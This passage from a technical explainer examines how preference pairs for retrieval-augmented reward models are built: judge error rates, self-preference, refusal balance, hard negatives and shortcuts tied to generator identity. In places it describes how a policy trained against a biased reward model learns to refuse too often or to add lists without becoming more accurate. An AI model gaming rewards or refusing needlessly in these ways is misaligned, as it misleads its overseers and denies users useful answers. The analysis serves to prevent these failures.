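### From wrong labels to wrong pairs

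A pair needs two correct labels, so errors add up. Let $g$ be the share of answers that are truly good, $a$ the chance that the judge passes a bad answer, and $b$ the chance that it fails a good one. If a developer draws the chosen answer at random from those that passed, the probability that it is truly good is

$$C = \frac{g(1-b)}{g(1-b) + (1-g)a}.$$

If the rejected answer comes at random from those that failed, the probability that it is truly bad is

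$$R = \frac{(1-g)(1-a)}{(1-g)(1-a) + gb}.$$

A pair is right with probability $CR$ and reversed with probability $(1-C)(1-R)$. In the remaining cases the two answers are of equal true quality.

Suppose that 70% of answers are good and the judge errs 10% of the time in each direction. Of every 100 answers, 66 pass, and 63 of these are good, so $C$ is about 95%. The other 34 fail, but only 27 of these are bad, so $R$ is about 79%. The rejected side is much less reliable because good answers are more common than bad ones, so wrongly failing just 10% of them puts 7 good answers among the 27 bad ones. About 76% of pairs are then right, 1% are reversed, and 23% join two answers of equal quality, usually both good.

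Reversed pairs are so rare that they hardly matter. Equal pairs do more damage, and how much depends on why the judge made its mistakes. If the mistakes are random, these pairs mostly waste training data without biasing the reward model in any particular direction. If the judge tends to fail good answers because they are long or use an unfamiliar format, the pairs train the same bias into the reward model. The judge's mistakes also make test scores less reliable. A reward model that recognised true quality perfectly would agree with all the correctly ordered pairs but only about half of the equal ones, so it would score only about 87% on test pairs labelled by the same judge.

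The error rates that Jacovi and colleagues measured give worse results. The table uses each judge's best factuality prompt and keeps the assumption that 70% of answers are good.

| Judge | Bad answers passed | Good answers failed | Right pairs | Reversed pairs | Equal pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed above | 10% | 10% | 76% | 1% | 23% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 56% | 5% | 62% | 4% | 33% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 45% | 11% | 55% | 6% | 39% |
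| GPT-4o | 32% | 17% | 54% | 5% | 41% |

Gemini produces the most correct pairs, even though it passes more than half of the bad answers. It rarely fails a good answer, and because so many of the answers are good, this keeps most mislabelled answers out of the rejected side. If only 30% of answers were good, passing bad ones would be the more harmful mistake. A developer therefore needs to know roughly how good the generator models are before deciding which errors to avoid.

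The calculation also assumes that every query has the same share of good answers. Suppose instead that half of the queries are easy, with 95% good answers, and half are hard, with 45%, so the average is still 70%. If the judge errs 10% of the time, only 32% of the answers it fails on easy queries are actually bad, because nearly all the answers to those queries are good and it fails some of them by mistake. If each query supplies one pair, about 32% of the pairs from easy queries and about 81% of those from hard queries are right, so 56% are right overall instead of 76%.

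When 14 answers to a query pass and one fails, the failing label is suspect. The simplest precautions are to have another judge check the failed answer or to drop queries with such lopsided labels. Dropping them loses some easy queries, so the developer would then have to rebalance the query types.

### One judge or several

Consistent bias in a judge would be a bigger problem than random mistakes. Coman and colleagues acknowledge that using the same model to classify both queries and answers may introduce bias, and they suggest that several labelling models would help. If DeepSeek-V3 misinterprets a search fragment when it rewrites the query, it will probably not detect the error when it judges the answers, because it is given only the rewritten version. The reference answer offers some protection because it comes from people who worked with the original query, so most answers would disagree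 with it after a bad rewrite. Queries with almost no eligible answers are therefore worth reading by hand.

Two of the generator models also come from DeepSeek. Jacovi and colleagues found that their judges generally rated their own answers higher than those of other models, by 3.23% on average, which agrees with earlier research on self-preference. The judges differed in this respect on the 860 public examples. Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed 87.7% of its own answers and 79.2% of GPT-4o's, a lead of 8.5 percentage points. Gemini 1.5 Pro, which had no answers of its own in this comparison, gave Claude a lead of 1.7 points, and GPT-4o rated Claude's answers 1.0 point above its own. On the private examples, Claude's lead in its own judgment was 4.8 points. Each of these pass rates has a margin of error of two or three points.

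In RAGferee, DeepSeek-V3 judged answers from two smaller models that had learned from a relative of it, but none of its own. If it passed 3% too many of the two models' answers, which made up about 13% of all answers, the bias would affect only about 0.4% of the labels, far fewer than ordinary mistakes would. That is unlikely to ruin the dataset, but the bias is still worth measuring because all the errors favour the same style of writing, which a reward model can learn. Balancing how often each generator model appears on the chosen side won't remove the bias, since the judge still decides which of each generator's answers pass.

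Judges differ in strictness much more than they favour their own answers. On the public examples, Gemini 1.5 Pro passed 86% of Claude 3.5 Haiku's answers, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed 82% and GPT-4o passed 67%. Switching judges could therefore change the labels of about a fifth of the answers, even if the criteria stayed the same.

This is the main reason for using several judges. If three judges each err 10% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority vote errs only 2.8% of the time, and the share of correct pairs in the earlier example rises from 76% to 93%. Keeping only answers on which all three agree would leave about 73% of the answers and make more than 99% of the pairs correct. The gains would be smaller with real judges, because they tend to mislabel the same difficult answers. Requiring unanimity also favours clear-cut cases, so the reward model would train on fewer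 subtle ones.

FACTS Grounding combines its judges' verdicts differently because it is meant to rank language models. It averages the three judges' factuality scores, which doesn't settle whether a particular answer passes. For eligibility, it disqualifies an answer only if all three judges find it ineligible, because Jacovi and colleagues wanted to remove only the worst answers and keep the focus on grounding. When building pairs, that rule would leave many doubtful answers on the chosen side. It is better to label an answer chosen only if all three judges pass it and rejected only if all three fail it, and to discard the rest.

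The extra judges only need to label the answers in the final pairs. If DeepSeek-V3 labelled 750,000 answers and 10,000 of them ended up in the final pairs, a second judge working at the same speed could check those 10,000 in about three and a half GPU hours. Some pairs would fail and need replacing, but even several rounds of this would take little compute. The extra judges should come from developers whose models wrote none of the answers.

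Adding more judges can't reveal a mistake that they all share, so some human labels are still necessary. People can read 200 answers that passed and 200 that failed, without seeing the verdicts. The share of good answers in the first group estimates $C$, and the share of bad answers in the second estimates $R$. If the true values were 95% and 79%, the standard errors would be about 1.5 and 3 percentage points, which is precise enough to show whether most of the pairs are sound. The sample should include each common type of query, because a judge that does well on simple facts may do badly on questions that require adding or comparing.

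## Turning labels into chosen and rejected answers

Once every answer has its labels, making pairs no longer requires a judge. Coman and colleagues apply one rule to answerable queries and another to unanswerable ones:

| Query | Chosen answer | Rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Answerable | Eligible and factual | Ineligible, or eligible but not factual |
| Unanswerable | Deflects | Attempts an answer |

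The rule for answerable queries doesn't use or need the deflection label, because a refusal should already fail on eligibility. For unanswerable queries, the rule uses only the deflection label.

### Six answers to one query

In an invented example, six generator models answer the query "How long does the ferry from Arden to Skell take, and how often does it run in winter?" The context states that the crossing takes 50 minutes, that the ferry runs twice a day in winter and that it carries 40 cars.

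| | Answer | Eligible | Factual |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The crossing takes 50 minutes. In winter the ferry runs twice a day. | Yes | Yes |
| B | The crossing takes 50 minutes. In winter the ferry runs twice a day. It carries 40 cars. | Yes | Yes |
| C | The crossing takes 50 minutes. In winter the ferry runs twice a day. It leaves at 8 and 4. | Yes | No |
| D | The ferry carries 40 cars. | No | Yes |
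| E | A refusal, in the fixed sentence from the prompt | No | Yes |
| F | The crossing takes two hours. In winter the ferry runs once a week. | No | No |

Six answers form 15 pairs. The rule allows eight of them, each with A or B as the chosen answer and one of the other four as the rejected answer. The remaining seven are ties, one between A and B and six among C, D, E and F. The rejected answer mostly determines what a reward model can learn from an allowed pair.

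| Rejected answer | What a reward model can learn from the pair |
|---|---|
| C | A detail without support in the context should lower the score |
| D | A true statement about the subject is no substitute for an answer |
| E | A refusal is wrong when the context contains the answer |
| F | Claims that contradict the context should lower the score |

B is a better chosen answer to pair with C than A is, because B and C have the same length and share their first two sentences, so they differ mainly in their departure times. If A were the chosen answer, C would also be longer than it, and the reward model could lower its loss by preferring short answers. When the rule allows several pairs, a developer can use the one whose answers are closest in length and format.

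Some of the tied answers differ in quality. A is more concise than B, and C would serve a traveller better than F. It is harder to decide whether C is better than E, because that depends on how much harm an invented departure time would do. Dropping all seven ties loses some information, but the developer doesn't have to decide cases like this.

### When a refusal is right

Now suppose the search found only passages about hotels in Skell. E becomes the only good answer and the other five are attempts, so the rule allows five pairs, each with E as the chosen answer. The ranking of A and E reverses, although the query and both answers are the same. A reward model can rank the two answers correctly in both situations only by reading the context.

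The two rules therefore push the score of a refusal in opposite directions, but they balance only if the dataset has enough pairs of both kinds. Let $U$ be the number of pairs for unanswerable queries, which all have a refusal on the chosen side, and let $D$ be the number of pairs for answerable queries with a refusal on the rejected side. Among pairs with exactly one refusal, "prefer the refusal" picks the chosen answer with a frequency of

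$$\frac{U}{U+D}.$$

RAGferee has 500 pairs for unanswerable queries and 4,500 for answerable ones. Coman and colleagues don't report how many of the 4,500 have a refusal as the rejected answer, so the table gives four possibilities.

| Answerable pairs that reject a refusal | Pairs with one refusal | "Prefer the refusal" is right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 500 | 100% |
| 90 (2%) | 590 | 85% |
| 500 (11%) | 1,000 | 50% |
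| 1,350 (30%) | 1,850 | 27% |

With 90 such pairs, a reward model that ignored the context could lower its loss by adding a fixed bonus of $\ln(500/90) \approx 1.7$ to every refusal, and a language model trained against it would learn to refuse too often. With 1,350, the reward model would learn a penalty instead. Refusals are easy to recognise because the prompt gave all the generator models the same sentence to use. A developer can use the existing deflection labels to count both kinds of pair, then add or remove pairs until the counts are about equal.

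### Hard and easy rejected answers

Machine-learning researchers call a rejected answer a negative, and a hard negative is one that closely resembles a good answer. D is an easy negative because anyone who compares it with the query can see that it doesn't address what was asked. C is a hard negative, since its departure times are plausible and might be true. Answers like C are more instructive for a RAG reward model because only a comparison with the context distinguishes them from good answers.

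If most negatives are easy, a reward model can do well without using the context. Suppose the rejected answer plainly misses the question in 80% of pairs, and in the other 20% it addresses the question but isn't supported by the context. A reward model that ignores the context could get all of the easy pairs and half of the hard ones right, for 90% accuracy. With equal numbers of easy and hard pairs, the same model would reach only 75%.

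Easy pairs harm training less than these figures suggest, because a pair has little effect once the model ranks it well. The gradient for a pair with a score difference of 4 is about 0.018, compared with 0.5 for a pair with equal scores, so one unlearned hard pair has as much influence as 28 well-learned easy ones. But easy pairs still use up the budget. Of 4,000 training pairs with the proportions above, only 800 would train the reward model to use the context.

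An ineligible answer can be a hard negative. F is ineligible because its figures are wrong, yet it addresses both parts of the question and sounds as confident as A. It helps to count answers like F separately from answers like D.

One test for easy negatives is to score the pairs with a reward model that doesn't get the context. If it is right much more than half the time, the pairs are too easy. Coman and colleagues trained four reward models without the context or the factuality label, and these were right on only 51% to 55% of RAGferee's test pairs. Few of the rejected answers probably had faults that were obvious without the context, although wrong labels would also bring the result closer to 50%.

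The same experiment can't show how much the hard negatives contributed. On ContextualJudgeBench, a benchmark for judging answers against a context, the four models lacked both the context and the factuality label and scored 16 to 20 percentage points lower than their counterparts that had both. Either omission could explain the drop. A cleaner experiment would give every reward model the context and vary only the rejected answers, with ineligible ones in one training set and eligible but unsupported ones in the other.

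A pair can be easy to rank even when its rejected answer is a hard negative. In one of RAGferee's sample pairs, the query is "Where does the body get the air that it needs?" and both answers correctly trace the air through the nose or mouth and the windpipe to the lungs. The rejected answer's main fault is probably a sentence about the diaphragm helping the lungs to expand and contract, which is true but not in the passages. The rule is meant to catch this kind of fault. However, the chosen answer also begins with seven paragraphs of reasoning that the generator model wrote before its final reply and ends with a list of citations, while the rejected answer has neither. A reward model could therefore rank this pair correctly by favouring long answers, visible reasoning or citations, without checking the claim about the diaphragm.

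Developers can also write hard negatives on purpose. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Agents via Planning*, did this for part of Plan-RewardBench, a benchmark of trajectory pairs. A trajectory is the full record of an AI agent's work on a task, including its messages, tool calls and their outputs. About 70% of the trajectories are ordinary runs by several models. Another 8% contain faults inserted by fixed rules, such as a dropped constraint or a wrong number. For the remaining 22%, the method makes a small edit to the agent's text in a high-scoring trajectory to introduce one intended fault, leaving the tool calls and their outputs unchanged.

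The equivalent for RAG would be to change 50 minutes to 40 in answer A. The original and edited answers would then have the same length, style and source, and differ only in the wrong fact. But because every edited answer is a rejected one, a reward model may learn to spot traces of editing. Wang and colleagues did not balance their task categories because adding more examples of the rare ones tended to produce negatives with little signal or with such traces. With 15 answers to each query, RAGferee probably has enough natural hard negatives, and edited ones are best kept for faults that rarely occur.

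### How many pairs a query yields

A query with $m$ passing and $k$ failing answers allows $mk$ chosen-rejected pairs. If 10 of 15 answers pass, 50 of the 105 possible pairings have one passing and one failing answer. A split of 7 and 8 allows the maximum of 56 pairs, while a split of 14 and 1 allows 14. If all the answers pass or all fail, the query allows no pairs.

If each of $n$ answers passes independently with probability $g$, the expected number of pairs is

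$$n(n-1)\,g\,(1-g).$$

Pairing every passing answer with every failing one gives an average of about 44 pairs for a query with 15 answers and a 70% pass rate. For an easy query with a 95% pass rate, the average is about 10, and 46% of such queries drop out because they have no failing answer. Pairing therefore changes the mix of query types, so Coman and colleagues do another round of stratified sampling afterwards.

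A set of 45,000 answerable queries would allow about two million pairs, at 44 pairs per query. Using them all would add much less information than two million independent pairs would, because pairs from the same query reuse the same answers. A query with 10 passing and 5 failing answers, for example, gives 50 pairs but only 15 different answers. If the judge wrongly failed one of the five, that answer would be on the rejected side of 10 pairs. The reward model would also see the same answers many times, always on the same side, which makes it easier to memorise individual answers than to learn what is wrong with them. A query with a 7–8 split would also count four times as much as one with a 14–1 split, for no good reason.

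Capping the number of pairs per query prevents most of this. One pair per query gives the widest variety for a given number of pairs, and RAGferee had more than enough queries for that, with 50,000 queries and a target of 5,000 pairs. Coman and colleagues write that they put diversity before quantity, though they don't state a cap.

If queries are scarce, a developer can take several pairs from each but use every answer only once, which allows at most five pairs for a 10–5 split. Two pairs is a sensible number for many answerable queries, one with an ineligible rejected answer and one with an eligible but unsupported rejected answer. A developer can also keep all the pairs and divide each pair's weight in the loss by the number of pairs from its query. This gives every query the same total weight, but the repeated text remains. Whatever the cap, all pairs from a query should go into the same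 set, either training or test. Otherwise the reward model will be tested on some answers it trained on.

### Degrees of quality that yes-or-no labels lose

Suppose a query asks for the side effects of a medicine, and the context lists six but the reference answer names two. An answer with those two and an answer with all six can both pass, so no pair shows that the longer list is more useful. Differences in conciseness are lost in the same way, as with A and B in the ferry example. Coman and colleagues acknowledge that such rules may miss finer distinctions in quality.

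RAGferee's test results fit this for completeness but not for conciseness. Its reward models were no better overall than general ones at recognising the more complete answer, but for question answering they were much better at recognising the more concise one. The rules don't cover conciseness, so the gain may be a side effect of the factuality label, which long answers are more likely to fail if every sentence needs support.

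The eligibility verdicts can restore some of the lost detail because they separate answers with no issues from those with minor ones. If the context fully supports an answer of each kind, pairing them gives an example of a small omission without another judge call. A second judge should still confirm such close cases.

Another way to form pairs is to grade the answers that pass. *From Captions to Rewards (CAREVL)* (Dai, Sun and colleagues, 2025) uses this approach to train a model that judges answers to questions about images. The model writes ten judgments for each question, and a separate language model grades them for relevance, accuracy, logic and clarity. The correct judgment with the highest grade becomes the chosen one, and all the others are rejected, including correct ones with lower grades. This preserves the differences among correct judgments, but up to nine pairs per question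 share the same chosen judgment.

### How far apart the two answers should be

When answers have graded scores, any two that score differently can form a pair, so the developer has to decide how large the gap should be. Pairing the best answer with a random lower-scoring one, as in UltraFeedback, makes the gap vary. If four answers score 9, 8, 5 and 2, the gap is equally likely to be 1, 4 or 7, so the dataset mixes close calls with obvious ones. Pairing the best of these answers with the worst would always give a gap of 7.

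The controlled tests of such choices concern direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. DPO uses the Bradley–Terry loss, but it replaces the reward model's score for an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ with

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)},$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model in training gives to the answer, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability from a frozen copy of the starting model, and $\beta$ is a constant. The pairs therefore directly change what the model writes, which can make them work differently than they would in a reward model.

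*Finding the Sweet Spot* (Xiao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) tested best-against-worst pairs on four language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Each model wrote between 5 and 200 answers per prompt, and an existing reward model scored them. Generating more answers did not steadily improve the results and often made them worse.

To find out why, Xiao and colleagues took seven of the 200 answers to each prompt: the best, the worst, and those closest to the mean score $\mu$ and to one and two standard deviations $\sigma$ on either side of it. These can form 21 kinds of pair, and they trained 84 models in all. The best results came from a chosen answer at the maximum or at $\mu+2\sigma$ and a rejected answer at $\mu-2\sigma$. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, pairing $\mu+2\sigma$ with $\mu-2\sigma$ gave a length-corrected win rate of 48.2% on AlpacaEval 2, a test of instruction-following, about three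 points higher than pairing the best answer with the worst. Pairing $\mu+2\sigma$ with $\mu+\sigma$, a much smaller gap, gave only 34.6%. Best-against-worst pairs gave the lowest training loss, which Xiao and colleagues consider a possible sign of overfitting.

One recommended rule takes the best of all the answers as chosen and the worst of five random ones as rejected. With 400 answers per prompt, this rule reached 49.1%, against 42.0% for best against worst. But the published result for best against worst with only five answers was 48.2%, so the rule mainly helps by avoiding the damage that very large samples cause. A dataset with 15 answers per query faces little risk of this, because if scores follow a normal distribution, the worst of 15 is on average 1.7 standard deviations below the mean, compared with about 2.7 for the worst of 200.

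*AIR* (He, Zhang et al., 2025) used DPO to train an 8-billion-parameter model on pairs of answers from 17 models, which a judge had scored from 0 to 9. Pairs whose chosen and rejected answers were 2 or 3 points apart gave an average benchmark score 1.3 points higher than pairs with a gap of 1, and 5.4 points higher than pairs with a gap of 4 or more. The level of the scores mattered even more. With the same distribution of gaps, pairs whose chosen answer scored 8 or 9 gave a benchmark score 9.4 points higher than pairs whose chosen answer scored 6 or less. The gains were smaller when *AIR* added its changes one after another on 14,000 pairs, with the moderate gap contributing 0.5 points and the higher scores 1.4.

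Wide gaps helped in one study and hurt in the other, but the gaps aren't on the same scale. For each prompt, Xiao and colleagues compared answers from a single model, so even an answer at $\mu-2\sigma$ was probably fairly normal. The other study used 17 models and a gap of at least 4 points out of 9, so many of its rejected answers must have been plain failures. Both sets of results support using a rejected answer that is clearly worse than the chosen one but not the worst available.

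It is unclear how much of this applies to reward models. DPO trains a language model to write like the chosen answers, so it makes sense that their quality matters. A reward model instead has to rank whatever answers it receives, including very poor ones. If it has trained only on pairs of good answers, its scores for bad ones may be unreliable, and reinforcement learning could push a language model towards bad answers with high scores. A reasonable compromise is to use mostly pairs with moderate gaps, plus a small share of obvious failures, such as the outputs that RAGferee's judge labels degenerate.

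He and colleagues also found that DPO worked better with prompts whose answers had similar scores than with prompts whose answers varied a lot. With yes-or-no labels, many of the prompts with similar scores yield no pairs, because all their answers pass.

### Comparing the two answers directly

A final side-by-side comparison can check pairs built from separate scores. In Plan-RewardBench, three judges score each trajectory from 1 to 5, and the median becomes its score. If the judges differ by two points or more, disagree about a serious fault, or give two candidates the same score, the case goes to a further review, and Wang and colleagues discard it if it is still unclear. They include pairs whose scores differ by 1 as well as pairs that differ by 2 or more, so the benchmark has both close and easier comparisons. A judge then compares the two trajectories side by side, and the pair stays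 only if the verdict agrees with the scores.

Such a check can remove many bad pairs. In the earlier example, 76% of pairs are right, 1% are reversed, and 23% contain answers of equal quality. If the comparison is correct for 90% of the pairs with a real difference and random for the equal ones, about 80% of all pairs pass the check, and 85% of those are right.

But Tripathi and colleagues found that judges comparing equally good answers tend to choose by style instead of guessing at random. The check would then remove half of the equal pairs, and the rest, about 15% of the new dataset, would all have the judge's preferred style on the chosen side. A reward model could learn to score that style instead of quality. It is safer to ask the judge a narrower question, such as which answer contains a statement that the context doesn't support, and to ask it with the answers in both orders.

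Two annotators also independently picked the better trajectory in 291 of the pairs in Plan-RewardBench. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance agreement, 1 for perfect agreement), ranged from 0.71 to 0.86 across the four types of task. These values show that people can judge the pairs consistently, but they don't measure how often people agreed with the language models' labels.

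A judge can also compare answers directly instead of labelling each one separately. For *OpenGenAlign*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2025) drew two of 12 generator models at random for each prompt and had OpenAI's reasoning model o3 compare their answers. The prompts come from three datasets, which cover question answering, restaurant descriptions and news summaries. The judge considers hallucination, comprehensiveness and verbosity, plus attribution for question answering. *RAG-Reward* chose the answer that won on most criteria. In *OpenGenAlign*, the judge instead gives an overall verdict with more weight on hallucination and comprehensiveness, and the majority of three such verdicts decides the winner. An answer with an invented fact should therefore win less often than in *RAG-Reward*, although it still can.

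This method is simple. Each pair takes two answers and three judge calls, and a prompt still yields a pair if both answers are good. The method also covers completeness and conciseness, which RAGferee's labels don't cover. However, a pair doesn't record why the rejected answer lost.

A reward model trained on the resulting 33,000 pairs agreed with o3 on 85.9% of test pairs, compared with 78.1% for the best existing reward model that Zhang and colleagues tested. On a sample of 300 pairs, the majority vote of three human annotators agreed with o3 81% of the time. The reward model matched o3 more often than the annotators did, which suggests that it learned some preferences specific to o3.

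None of these experiments compares reward models trained on the same answers using RAGferee's rules and using direct comparison. The closest evidence again comes from DPO. He and colleagues kept the prompts and the number of pairs the same and changed only how the judge assessed the answers. Scoring each answer alone led to an average benchmark score of 43.5, against 41.5 for scoring two together. With detailed guidelines for each task, the average fell further, to 40.3. These results modestly favour judging answers separately. Direct comparison is more useful as a supplement, for choosing between two answers that both pass.

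Any of these rules can produce pairs in which the source of an answer predicts whether it was chosen. He et al. tested an extreme case with DPO. The average score on three benchmarks was 29.4 when the model in training and the outside models each supplied both chosen and rejected answers. It fell to 23.4 when all the chosen answers came from the model in training and all the rejected ones from outside models, and to 15.9 when the sides were swapped. DPO itself may explain much of the drop to 15.9, because training then lowers the probability of everything the model tends to write. That doesn't explain the drop to 23.4, where the model's own answers were chosen. He et al. suspect that the model learned superficial patterns that distinguish the sources, and a reward model could learn the same patterns.

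## How uneven use of generator models creates shortcuts

If some generator models pass the judge more often than others, the pairing rule puts their answers on the chosen side more often. The source of an answer can then predict whether it is the chosen one, even if nobody sorts the models into good and bad. A reward model that can recognise those models' answers can lower its loss by preferring them regardless of their content. Coman and colleagues balance their pairs to "avoid favouring any model based on surface-level clues".

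### Two generator models

Suppose that generator model A passes 80% of the time and generator model B 40%, independently of each other. Each query then has four possible outcomes:

| | B passes | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| A passes | 32% (tie) | 48% (A chosen) |
| A fails | 8% (B chosen) | 12% (tie) |

Only 56% of queries yield a pair, and model A wrote the chosen answer in 48 of every 56 pairs. Always preferring model A's answer is therefore correct for 86% of pairs.

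A passes twice as often as B, yet its answers are on the chosen side six times as often. The difference grows because a pair needs one model to pass and the other to fail, and A is better at both. If the pass rates are $a$ and $b$, the ratio of pairs with A chosen to pairs with B chosen is

$$\frac{a(1-b)}{b(1-a)},$$

which is A's odds of passing divided by B's. Two very good models can therefore produce almost as much skew as a good one and a poor one:

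| A passes | B passes | Queries that yield a pair | "Prefer A" is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 40% | 56% | 86% |
| 75% | 65% | 43% | 62% |
| 98% | 90% | 12% | 84% |

In practice, the two models' outcomes are correlated because both tend to fail on hard queries, and this makes the skew worse. Suppose the share of queries that both models pass is 36% instead of 32%, with each model's pass rate unchanged. The extra ties take four percentage points from each kind of pair, leaving A chosen on 44% of queries and B chosen on 4%. "Prefer A" is then right for 92% of pairs.

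### The offset in the Bradley–Terry loss

The effect on training is easiest to see if the score of an answer $y$ to a query $x$ has two parts,

$$r(x,y) = s(x,y) + b_m,$$

where $s$ depends on the content and $b_m$ is an offset that is the same for every answer from generator model $m$. Reward models have no such term built in, but one that can recognise a generator's answers can behave as if it had. For a pair whose chosen answer comes from model $i$ and whose rejected answer comes from model $j$, the loss is

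$$L = -\log \sigma(s_c - s_r + b_i - b_j).$$

If one model wrote both answers, the offsets cancel. Otherwise the pair pulls $b_i$ up and $b_j$ down, each with a force of one minus the preference probability. When all scores are zero, that probability is one half for every pair, so the gradient of the total loss is

$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{total}}}{\partial b_m} = -\frac{C_m - R_m}{2},$$

where $C_m$ and $R_m$ count the pairs in which model $m$ wrote the chosen and the rejected answer. Training moves against the gradient, so the offset rises for a model with more chosen answers than rejected ones. In 560 pairs from the example, A has 480 chosen and 80 rejected answers. Its offset starts with an upward pull of 200, and B's with a downward pull of the same size. Equal counts would make both pulls zero.

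If the reward model learns nothing else, the difference between the offsets settles at $\ln(480/80) = \ln 6 \approx 1.79$, and the average loss falls from 0.69 to 0.41. With more than two generator models, the offsets are the same ratings a statistician would get by treating each pair as a match between two models.

Coman and colleagues balanced RAGferee's 5,000 pairs, so their imbalances are much smaller. OLMo 2 32B has the largest gap, with 307 chosen and 435 rejected answers. If only this model had an offset, the best value for that offset would be about $\ln(307/435) \approx -0.35$.

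The offset also weakens what the content score learns. Once it reaches 1.79, a pair with A chosen has a preference probability of 86%, so the size of its gradient on the content score is 0.14 instead of 0.5. The gradient for each of the 80 pairs with B chosen rises to 0.86, but the total across all 560 pairs falls from 280 to 137. The content score therefore receives about half the training signal it would have received without the shortcut.

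Learning the shortcut reduces the loss less when the content score is already good. If the content score already ranked every pair correctly by a margin of 4, the best offset would still be about 0.9, but learning it would lower the average loss by less than 0.006, compared with 0.28 at the start. The reward model is therefore most likely to learn the shortcut where content is hard to assess. RAG pairs are probably among the riskier kinds, because checking a claim against ten retrieved passages is harder than noticing a writing style.

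### Why equal counts may not be enough

Equal counts guarantee that the offsets feel no pull only while the scores are zero. Suppose a dataset has 100 pairs with A chosen over B and 100 with B chosen over A. After some training, the content score separates the two answers by 2 whenever A wrote the chosen one, but by only 0.5 whenever B did. Each pair that favours A now pulls with a force of 0.12, and each pair that favours B with a force of 0.38. With $d = b_A - b_B$, the pulls cancel when

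$$2 + d = 0.5 - d,$$

so $d = -0.75$. B's answers receive a bonus of 0.75, although each model wrote exactly half of the chosen answers.

A difference like this is quite likely when A is the stronger model. Many of B's failures will be obvious, such as answers to a different question, while A fails less often and probably in subtler ways. Pairs where the rejected answer came from A are then harder to rank by content.

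Judge errors push in the same direction. Suppose 80% of A's answers and 40% of B's are truly good, and the judge errs 10% of the time either way. Among the answers the judge fails, 31% of A's and 7% of B's are actually good. A pair with A chosen over B is right about 91% of the time, but a pair with B chosen over A is right only 59% of the time. A reward model can't learn to rank the mislabelled pairs by quality, so they keep pulling the offset towards B. Balancing the counts can therefore replace a large bonus for the stronger model with a smaller one for the weaker model.

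### How a reward model can recognise a generator

The text of an answer usually contains clues to which model generated it, even though the reward model doesn't receive the generator's name as input. One model answers in a sentence and another in three paragraphs, even if the prompt asks both to be concise. Some models use bullet points and bold type where others write plain prose. Many also have stock phrases, such as "Based on the provided references" at the start of every answer.

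A feature can act as a shortcut even if it only partly predicts which generator wrote an answer. Suppose A writes lists in 70% of its answers and B in 20%, and lists are neither better nor worse than prose. Among pairs in which exactly one answer is a list, A wrote the list 90% of the time. Since A also wrote 86% of the chosen answers, always preferring the list is right in 79% of these pairs, nearly as often as always preferring A's answer.

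RAGferee's shared prompt removes some clues to which model wrote an answer, such as the wording of refusals. Reasoning text is a much stronger clue, because QwQ-32B and the two DeepSeek models write it and most of the others don't. The sample pair about breathing shows that Coman and colleagues did not remove it from every answer.

If the reasoning text also remained in the training pairs, a reward model could recognise these three models from their opening lines. They wrote 19.9% of the chosen answers and 17.6% of the rejected ones, so preferring the answer with reasoning would be right in about 54% of the pairs where only one answer has it. This shortcut is weak, though it could be stronger within some query types. Anyone training on the released dataset should first search it for reasoning text.

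### Why the shortcut fails in use

When a reward model picks the best of several answers, or scores answers during reinforcement learning, the answers usually all come from one model. An offset for that model adds the same amount to every score, so it doesn't change the ranking. A reward model that had learned only to prefer model A's answers would be right on 86% of test pairs made like the training pairs, but on only 50% of pairs where model B wrote both answers.

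*Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ye, Zheng and Zhang, 2025) defines a shortcut by a gap in performance. A reward model that relies on a shortcut does well on new pairs from the training distribution, but much worse on pairs where the feature it relies on no longer accompanies the better answer. The paper's example is sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user. If most of the chosen answers in training agree with the user, a reward model can learn to score agreement, and it then fails when the better answer disagrees. A test set split off at random from the training pairs can't reveal the problem, because it has the same correlations.

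Reward models learn to favour features such as lists, which vary from answer to answer, so the bias affects rankings even when one model writes all the answers. B writes lists in a fifth of its answers, and the reward model will tend to prefer those to B's other answers. A fixed bonus for each generator model would not change these rankings, because it would raise all of B's scores equally. The problem is worse in reinforcement learning, because the model in training can change its style. It can raise its reward by writing more lists, as A does, without becoming more accurate.

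### When authorship is useful

Strong models write better answers on average, so a reward model has some reason to score their answers higher. Some systems send a query to several language models and keep the best answer. There, if exactly one of the two answers passes and the content score can't separate them, choosing A's answer is right six times out of seven. This advantage lasts only as long as the models and queries stay similar to those in the training pairs. A new model has no track record, and B may be better for some types of query.

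Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, train reward models to recognise authorship on purpose. Their method, POLAR, compares a candidate answer with a reference answer to the same prompt. The training has two stages:

1. In pre-training, each example has two answers from one language model and one from another. The Bradley–Terry loss teaches the reward model to give a higher score to two answers by the same model than to two by different models. Nobody has to label their quality.
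2. In fine-tuning, people rank three answers from a single model. With the best answer as the reference, the reward model learns to score the second-best above the worst.

In use, the reward model scores each new answer by comparing it with a reference from a person or a strong language model.

Dou and colleagues tested whether their reward model, POLAR, and five existing ones could pick the second-best answer over the third-best when the best served as the reference. On science and technology questions, the 7-billion-parameter version of POLAR was right 81.0% of the time, against 54.8% for the best existing model. Reinforcement learning with POLAR raised Llama-3.1-8B's average on 20 benchmarks from 47.4 to 56.3, compared with 49.6 when it was trained with the best existing reward model.

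The reference answers account for some of this improvement. In a separate experiment with InternLM3-8B, a conventional reward model of the same size averaged 59.7. Adding references raised the average to 60.8, and pre-training the model to tell authors apart added about 2.4 points more, bringing it to 63.2.

These results are compatible with the problem in the two-model example, because POLAR never learns that one particular language model is better. Dou and colleagues draw the language models at random, so each is as likely to supply the matching answer as the non-matching one, and a fixed bonus for model A would not lower the loss. In the second stage, when the reward model learns about quality, all three answers come from the same language model. POLAR also needs a reference answer for every query, which a RAG system doesn't have when a user asks something new.

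The same work suggests that larger reward models recognise authors more easily. In models with 50 million to 1 billion parameters, each doubling in size lowered the loss on the pre-training task by about 3%. A larger reward model may therefore learn the shortcut more easily if its training pairs are uneven.

### Evidence about generator identity

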